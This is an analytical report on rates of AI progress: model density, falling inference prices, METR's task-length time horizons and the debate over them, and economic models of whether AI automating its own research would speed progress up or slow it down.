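To estimate N_eff, Xiao and colleagues first fitted a scaling law to the reference models, which gives loss as a function of size. They then fitted a curve relating loss to benchmark scores. Working backwards from a new model's scores gives a loss, and the loss gives a number of parameters. Finally they took the densest models available at each date and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of density:

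ln ρ_max = A × t + B

The doubling time is ln 2 / A, where A is the exponential growth rate. The early version of the law, fitted to 29 open models, gave a doubling time of about 3.3 months, according to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026). The later figure is about 3.5 months, which is nearly 11-fold growth a year. If the law held for all abilities, a phone could next year run a model as capable as one that needs a workstation today.

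But density can rise without better algorithms, because a developer can make up for a model's smaller size by training it on more data. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model half Chinchilla's size reaches the same loss with 2.6 times as many tokens. That model is twice as dense and takes less compute to run, but it takes 30% more compute to train, so its higher density doesn't show that training has become more efficient.

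Distillation raises density for the same reason it speeds up catch-up. Relying on benchmarks is also a problem, as Xiao and colleagues partly acknowledge. They write that nobody can yet accurately measure a language model's absolute ability, so they measure relative density with widely used benchmarks. If developers train towards those benchmarks, density rises faster than general ability.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on factual questions, and fitted their accuracy to model size and release date. If density doubled every 3.5 months for factual knowledge, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. It rose by about 1.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers accept that density has increased on reasoning benchmarks. They argue that a model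 can learn to use its weights more efficiently for reasoning and language, but that each fact takes up a minimum amount of room regardless of the training method.

So the densing law describes reasoning benchmarks reasonably well but hardly applies to factual recall. This may not matter much for a small model that can search for facts, but it will limit one that has to answer from memory.

### The price of a fixed ability

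Most users never train a model and see only the price of running one. That price depends on the cost of chips and the profit that companies add, as well as on algorithms.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress*. They calculated what it cost to run each model on a whole benchmark by combining archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens the model used. They then estimated how fast this cost fell for models with the same score, considering only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Their two main benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

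| Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open-weight models, after allowing for cheaper chips | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Looking only at these models therefore removes most of the effect of shrinking profit margins. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues divided the yearly fall in these models' prices by the improvement in chips and attributed the remainder, about threefold a year, to algorithms. They assumed that chip costs drop 30% a year, but the source they cite found a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which is a 23% fall in cost. Correcting this raises their estimate only to about 3.5-fold.

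The uncertainty is much larger than that. The 90% interval for the threefold estimate runs from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME. When the team included every open-weight model instead of only the best-value ones, the AIME estimate dropped to 1.9-fold and GPQA Diamond showed no clear improvement. The team suggests that the developers of the other models had different priorities, such as speed. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the team had so few models that the data are consistent with no progress.

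"Algorithms" here means everything that chips and margins don't explain, including distillation, better data and more efficient ways of running the same model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that many tricks for running a model more efficiently, such as storing weights with fewer bits, don't reduce the number of operations and so don't appear in the training-efficiency figures. These tricks matter just as much for cost, but each can only reduce it so far. If they supplied much of the threefold gain, that pace will be hard to sustain.

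Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated a faster decline in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, which Epoch AI published in September 2026. They tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell more slowly for games, at seven- to tenfold a year, and faster for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold.

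Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, reaching that score cost 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for 0.04 cents, about 725 times less. That is a fall of around 80-fold a year, far above the average, because prices fall fastest when an ability is new. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge a premium until competitors arrive.

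They also find that the price of AI fell four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than that of computing, 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries and 54 times faster than that of electricity in the century to 1973. These must be ratios of logarithmic rates, since dividing AI's 13-fold fall by 18 gives a number below one, which would mean that batteries got more expensive. Converted back, the ratios imply the following yearly falls in price.

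| Technology | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 47% |
| Computing | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 13% |
| Electricity, century to 1973 | 5% |

The ranking is probably right because the gaps are so large, but the comparison is biased in AI's favor. A kilowatt-hour is the same product every year, while a model's benchmark score can improve without the model becoming equally more useful. The AI figure also covers only about five years at the start of a new industry, while the electricity figure covers a century. And AI prices may be low partly because investors are paying for some of the service, as a reader objected under the article, in which case some of the price drop could reverse.

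### Why the price estimates disagree

Epoch AI's earlier work, from 2025, found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons why their price study found a lower figure. The earlier work used the price per token, but reasoning models write many more tokens per answer, so answers don't always get cheaper when tokens do. It also included 2023, when prices may have dropped unusually fast, and had far fewer models per benchmark.

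The estimated rate also depends on which scores are measured. In the same study, the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. When data are scarce, the method of fitting the trend line can also change the estimate greatly. A LessWrong analysis of coding benchmarks, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, fitted the same data from the Aider Polyglot test in three ways and got halving times of 2.4, 1.4 and 1.0 months, equivalent to yearly falls of about 31-fold, 365-fold and 3,200-fold.

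The lowest estimate comes from an economist's price index. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 list prices, estimated each model's ability from its benchmark scores, and calculated how the price per token changed at constant ability from January 2025 to July 2026. The price fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.1-fold to 2.4-fold.

| Estimate | Period | What it tracks | Yearly fall |
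|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | From 2023 | Price per token at a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023–2026 | Cheapest way to reach a score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024–November 2025 | Cost of a benchmark run, best-value models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | January 2025–July 2026 | List price per token, all listed models | 1.7-fold |

Most of the gap between 13-fold and 1.7-fold comes from which models each estimate counts. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can do the job, so a single very cheap release can move their figure immediately. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that are poor value. Buyers who always switch to the best offer will see prices fall at something like the 13-fold rate. Those who stay with one supplier may see almost no fall. Companies rarely cut the price of a model once it is on sale, and Zhu found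 that the prices of existing models fell only about 7% a year.

Zhu also found evidence that benchmark scores exaggerate the fall in price. Six of the nine main benchmarks that could be tested showed a pattern expected if their questions had leaked into training data. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of the models, but it roughly halved the estimated fall under two of Zhu's three methods, because a price index depends on how much better one model is than another, not just on their order. Catch-up estimates and the densing law also depend on the size of that gap, so the same leak would inflate them.

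Zhu's data don't establish that the price of a completed task has fallen, but they include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold estimate. For a buyer who shops around, the best-supported range for the fall in price is five- to 13-fold a year. This isn't a rate of algorithmic progress, because it also includes the effects of chips, competition and possibly subsidies.

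### Falling prices and rising bills

Matching a given level of AI performance is getting cheaper, but few buyers want to stay at the same level. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose three- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of matching an old score fell five- to tenfold. The best models cost more to run because they are larger and reason for longer. If inference gets ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs 100 times as much of it, running the best model costs ten times as much as before. The rates of increase are uncertain because only five to seven models set a new record on each benchmark. In one extreme case, OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

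Higher spending therefore explains some of the apparent progress. On GPQA Diamond, the scores of the best-value models improved only about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the test constant. The difference was much smaller on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have helped more on those two tests, since it can improve a model without making each answer more expensive.

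Suppose a company sends a million queries a month to the newest AI model at one cent each, for a monthly bill of $10,000. If prices fall tenfold over the next year, answers of the same quality will cost it $1,000 a month. But if the company switches to the latest model, and that model costs five times as much per query as the old one originally did, its bill will rise to $50,000. It may also send more queries as it finds new uses for the better model. Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on compute grows three- to fourfold a year, which reflects the same growth in demand along with the cost of training.

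A forecast of when AI will be cheap enough to do a particular job should use the price of a fixed level of ability, and the result depends heavily on which estimate of the price decline it uses. A task that costs $3,000 when a model first manages it would cost about $120 two years later if prices fell fivefold a year, and about $18 if they fell 13-fold. Neither figure includes failed attempts or the time a person spends checking the result, and that time may not get cheaper nearly as fast.

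## Is there a growth law for what AI can do?

Buyers pay less each year for a fixed level of AI ability, and the best models keep getting better. METR measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, which has grown exponentially since 2019. By its latest estimate, the length doubles every 3.6 months. That growth rate has held up better under checking than the lengths themselves, but it mainly describes software tasks that can be graded automatically.

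### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long.
2. Each AI model attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
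3. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which gives its chance of success at any task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. METR plots it against the model's release date.

The first version had 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably holds a password, took people a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies took eight hours. This range lets METR put very different models on one chart. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 could do tasks of about two seconds, while GPT-5 could do tasks of about three hours, about 5,400 times as long.

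The fitted curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which makes β about 0.86. On that curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours completes a little over a third of 80-hour tasks, 88% of four-hour tasks, and 99% of tasks that take about 12 minutes. The 12-minute figure is uncertain. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

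A 40-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, so the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, so an experienced employee would often be much faster.

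### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Results from 2024 models suggest a faster pace, possibly a doubling every four months, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time over the whole series stayed at 196 days, but for models since 2023 it dropped from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the enlarged one. The models were mostly the same, but the change of suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the enlarged suite probably has a slightly different mix of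 difficulty.

The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026 with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months.

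| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2019 | 6.4 months | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Recent frontier models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The 2025 estimates can now be checked against later results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about an hour on the revised tasks. Over the next twenty months, a seven-month doubling time would have raised that to about seven hours, and a four-month doubling time to 32 hours. The four-month forecast is much closer to a work week, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Farmer and Lafond's finding that longer histories give better forecasts would have misled a forecaster here. The faster estimate had little support in 2025. According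 to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, only six data points drove it.

Even a forecaster who allowed for some acceleration guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in mid-January that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours, or one work week. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for the previous leader, which had come out only two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who now works at METR, called her forecasts much too conservative.

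The growth still looks exponential rather than hyperbolic. When METR compared curves on data up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Growth has since sped up, but the 3.6-month doubling time is no shorter than the one METR found with its first set of tasks for models since 2024. That looks more like a single increase in the growth rate around 2024 than a continuing one. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. The November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

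### Tasks that need judgment

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and METR's original tasks were all of that kind. The November update therefore added tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

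There was some progress. METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That seems inconsistent with finding none of the designs useful, unless the bar is set below usefulness. Two ratings a year apart also can't give a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the researchers on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

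Earlier evidence suggests that messy work lowers the horizon more than it slows the growth. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. Models did worse on messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves. METR found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their whole result instead of running automatic checks. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and computer use, but with horizons of very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

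Longer tasks are harder to measure. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, none of which took more than 30 hours. It had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. Adding longer tasks fixes the shortage at the top of the range, but few people will spend a week or more on a test, so the lengths of these tasks are mostly estimates too.

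### A straight line on one scale, an exponential on another

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model's general ability. It uses item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together, based on which questions each test-taker got right (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). This lets Epoch AI combine many benchmarks, but an ECI point has no everyday meaning, while an hour of human work does.

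According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Anthropic's ECI scores have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, according to the account of METR's assessment of the company in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

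The ECI trend is a straight line, with no exponential in sight, yet it can describe the same progress as METR's chart. The logistic curve shows why. If all models share the same β, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − β × ln t

where a is the model's ability. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the time horizon is

h = e^(a/β)

Adding a fixed amount to ability, a, multiplies the horizon, h, by a fixed factor, so the horizon grows exponentially if ability rises in a straight line. With β at 0.86, tenfold growth in the horizon each year raises the odds of success on any given task about 7.3-fold. If the best model completes a task 10% of the time this year, next year's best model would complete it about 45% of the time.

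Suppose ECI points are proportional to a. If 14 points a year goes with a 3.6-month doubling time, each doubling of the horizon takes 4.2 points. At 6 points a year, the horizon would double every 8.4 months, not far from the seven months in METR's first estimate. The two measures are therefore consistent on the change that reasoning models brought. The conversion is rough, though, because METR's 2.9-month doubling time would give 3.4 points per doubling, and the two measures cover different tasks.

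Whether AI progress is linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale chosen. The scale also affects how much improvement a steady trend represents. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data on 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of task length. They found that difficulty hardly rises for tasks between two and 30 minutes long, and rises fairly evenly elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about an hour, so part of the growth between them took less improvement than the chart suggests.

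The same thing could happen again at greater lengths. If a month-long task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a week-long one, the horizon will rise sharply while ability improves at its usual pace, but if long tasks need some skill that short ones don't, the horizon will stall. Nguyen and Fithian's data can't show which will happen, because the longest tasks take about 30 hours.

### Checking the trend

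ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data in November 2026. METR takes each task's length as known exactly, although some tasks had few successful human attempts, or none. The reanalysis carried that uncertainty through to the results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves moved much more:

- Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28% to 47%.
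- A systematic error in task lengths, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

The doubling time is robust because an error that affects all lengths equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Such an error also has little effect on forecasts of when AI will reach a given horizon, since a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress at the current pace.

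An error that grows with task length would change the measured growth rate. The best horizon went from about an hour to about 40 hours in roughly 20 months, or 5.3 doublings. If the week-long tasks are half as long as METR thinks, the horizon doubled 4.3 times, and the doubling time was 4.6 months instead of 3.8. METR (2026) found that a fifth of its estimated lengths are probably off by more than a factor of four. The longest tasks on a noisy list are likely to be overestimates, which would exaggerate growth. But METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, who finish sooner, which would make those tasks look too short and understate growth. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data.

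The choice of tasks matters more than either. In the January revision, new tasks alone cut the doubling time since 2023 by about 20%. A few tasks can also distort a single model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed almost 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, yet had an official horizon of 59 minutes. Its failure on all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, mostly cybersecurity contests, pulled the fitted curve down.

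Estimates had become loose by early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, for example, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the data, which gave 50% horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5. Part of the problem is that a logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks. When a model does fail one, the whole fitted curve flattens, which raises the 50% horizon. METR found that passing every task under 15 minutes would have lowered Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to nine.

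Critics also suspect that developers train their models on tasks like METR's, or even on METR's own tasks, about 15% of which are public. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than about 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon dropped 40%, to a little over seven hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR believes the drop comes from a few optimization problems, a type of task the model is generally good at.

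The broader version is harder to dismiss, because a developer can train a model on thousands of coding problems that a program can check without ever seeing METR's. The model does get better at METR's tasks, so the measurement isn't wrong, but the model's time horizon will grow faster than its ability at work that a program can't check.

### Horizons on real work

AI companies have begun to publish how well their agents do on employees' tasks. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs down to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

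Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses this data and similar figures from Google to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's chart implies. He had no METR measurements for these models, so he estimated their horizons from their ECI scores. He also compared the companies' data with *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of very fast progress. The table gives his ratios at 80% success.

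| Predicted 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
|---|---|---|
| From ECI, for the same model | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| *AI 2027* | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |
| From ECI, for the best model on September 1, 2026 | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |

The prediction in the last row was 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons behind it were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied, so the gap is widening.

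The claim about growth matters more than the size of the gap. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real-work horizons also double every 3.6 months, they are about a year and a half behind METR's chart, and a forecaster can shift the dates by that much. If they grow much more slowly, METR's trend is little help in predicting when AI will do most of a researcher's job.

OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour tasks don't clearly support slower growth. The success rate rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, a 2.9-fold increase in the odds of success. On a logistic curve with METR's β of 0.86, that requires the horizon to grow 3.4-fold, doubling every four months. The large gap between OpenAI's internal 50% and 80% horizons suggests a flatter curve, on which the same gain would require even more growth in the horizon. But Naam looked at 80% success and a shorter period, so both results could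 hold. OpenAI's agents might be getting better at hard tasks while still failing many easy ones. On METR's own tasks, though, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

### Replies to Naam

Naam lists three objections from critics, one of which is that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, for example because the agent lacks access to something it needs or because the idea behind the task doesn't work. METR's first set had no such tasks, since a person had completed each one at least once. A few impossible tasks can greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With METR's β, the impossible tasks then cut the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length, but the 50% horizon only to two-thirds. If 20% are impossible, no task is short enough for an 80% success rate.

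That makes 50% success the fairer comparison, but a gap remains. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of about two hours. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week is also for 50% success, and OpenAI's staff were using models about as good, the gap is roughly 20-fold.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain part of the last row of the table, which compares the companies' data with the best model from any developer. It can't explain the first row, where the prediction and the data are for the same model.

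The last objection, that ECI may be a poor basis for estimating horizons, has some force. ECI covers many benchmarks besides software, and converting it into hours beyond METR's older tasks means extrapolating. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours and its 80% horizon is a fifth as long, the 80% horizon is about eight hours, less than a third of the 26.7 hours Naam derived for the best model on September 1. Using eight hours would cut the 133-fold gap to about 40-fold.

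Much of the remaining gap may come from whose time is used to set a task's length. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix issues from METR's own software projects, and the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI performance on those issues matched METR's horizons only when task length was based on the contractors' times. OpenAI's estimates probably reflect how long its own researchers would take. If so, a two-hour task at OpenAI might take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours, which would account for most of the 20-fold gap. This explanation supports METR's measurements but not every use of them. Naam warns that a company will be disappointed if it expects an agent with a 40-hour horizon to take over a week of an experienced researcher's work.

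Better data could settle most of this. METR could measure the models that OpenAI and Google use internally, which would remove the need to convert from ECI. The companies could time both an insider and a newcomer on a random sample of their tasks, and have people try the tasks that agents failed to find out how many are impossible. For the growth rate, the most useful experiment would be to save one month's tasks and run each new model on them. Researchers probably hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hold down the measured horizon even if the agents were improving as fast as METR's chart implies.

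The same data from Anthropic would show whether the gap is similar at a third company. Naam complains that Anthropic has published much less than OpenAI. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for an assessment in November 2026, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

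## Does progress slow as ideas get harder to find, or speed up as AI does research?

A technology can improve at a steady rate even as each gain takes more research than the last, because the number of people working on it usually grows. When research budgets stop growing, such a trend slows down. AI could instead speed up its own progress, because once it does much of the research on AI, each better model adds to the effort that goes into the next. Whether progress slows or speeds up depends largely on how fast ideas get harder to find.

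### More researchers for every doubling

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. They counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so spending on equipment counts too. They found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). At that rate, the research effort needed to double chip density itself doubles about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in other industries and inside individual companies. The blog Nintil cites a later study that applied their method outside the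 United States and also found a decline.

Whether ideas are getting harder to find depends on how progress is measured. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early draft, argues that nobody should expect constant exponential growth. Chips had become tens of millions of times denser since the 1970s, so the latest doubling added far more transistors than the early ones did and unsurprisingly took more people. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", since each researcher now adds many more transistors than before. But each doubling still needs ever more research, so the objection doesn't help a forecaster judge whether the doublings will continue.

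Factories have become more expensive too. Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. A leading factory cost roughly $1.5 billion in the mid-1990s, so the law predicts more than $200 billion by 2024. That year the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC put the cost of its first three factories in Arizona at $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. The cost had therefore doubled about every seven and a half years rather than every four. Even so, few companies could keep up with the cost. More than 20 made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still do.

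### Eroom's law

Drug research has had a worse record than chip research. Jack Scannell and colleagues showed in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012) that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. Each chip researcher now achieves a smaller percentage gain than before, but drug companies got a smaller number of new drugs for the same money.

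Part of the explanation is that old drugs remain useful. A new chip only has to beat last year's chip, which soon leaves the market, while a new drug for high blood pressure competes with every effective one already approved, most of which are now cheap. Scannell and colleagues also blamed stricter regulators, companies' habit of adding staff and money, and too much faith in screening huge numbers of molecules against a single target.

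The 60-year decline stopped around 2010, shortly before they named it. American regulators approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024. Research spending has roughly doubled since 2010, so output per dollar has held level or risen a little. *Breaking Eroom's Law*, a 2020 follow-up that Scannell co-wrote, attributes much of the recovery to better information about which biological targets matter. Companies also moved toward rare diseases and cancers, where a drug often faces less competition.

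### An equation for research progress

Economists describe these patterns with an idea-production equation:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each 1% rise in A lowers the growth rate by about β percent if research effort stays the same.

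With a fixed number of researchers, then, growth slows as A rises. To keep it steady, R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. If g_R is the growth rate of effort and g_A that of the technology, this means

λ × g_R = β × g_A, or g_A = (λ/β) × g_R

The ratio λ/β, usually written r, measures how much growth in technology each percentage point of growth in research effort sustains. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it the "returns to research".

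For chips, doubling every two years means continuous growth of about 35% a year. Research effort had to grow 6.8% a year to sustain it, so r is about 5. For the whole economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, so r is 0.31. It estimates that research effort grew 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015, enough to sustain technology growth of about 1.3% a year. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but the same growth in research effort produced 16 times as much growth in chip technology as in technology across the whole economy.

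### When AI does the research

Suppose AI does all the research, and A is the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Substituting R = cA gives

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as A rises, so growth is hyperbolic. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing. The table shows three cases in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes eight months, roughly the pace that the best-known study found for language-model algorithms.

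| β | r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 8 months | 4.6 months | 2.3 months | 3.9 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months | 6.7 years |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 8 months | 3.5 years | 28 years | 81 years |

A small change in the exponents therefore makes the difference between an explosion and near-stagnation. But an r below 1 leads to stagnation only if nothing else adds to research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a decade in which AI research effort grows fivefold a year, partly because companies keep building more computers. Even with an r of 0.31, technology in general would improve about 50-fold, which would take more than 300 years at the usual pace.

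### Is the ratio above 1 for AI software?

*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, relies on a study by Erdil and colleagues that estimated r at about 1.25 for software such as computer vision and chess programs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

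These estimates rest on weak data. Nobody has a good count of research effort in AI, which includes people, the computers they experiment on and, lately, AI agents. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a simpler method. Under steady growth, r is just the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of effort. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that effort also triples, which gives

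r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

That is exactly on the border, but the result depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth. If efficiency grows 2.1-fold a year, the lowest of the main estimates for language models, r is 0.68. If it grows tenfold a year, as one 2026 estimate for the whole development process suggests, r is 2.1. If part of the measured efficiency gain comes from larger training runs rather than from research, r is lower than calculated.

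Cunningham and colleagues also ask a more immediate question, which is whether AI already helps enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. AI doesn't yet do all the research, so they multiply r by two more numbers:

r × s × 6.5 > 1

Here s is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and 6.5 is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). If r is 1, s has to be at least 15%.

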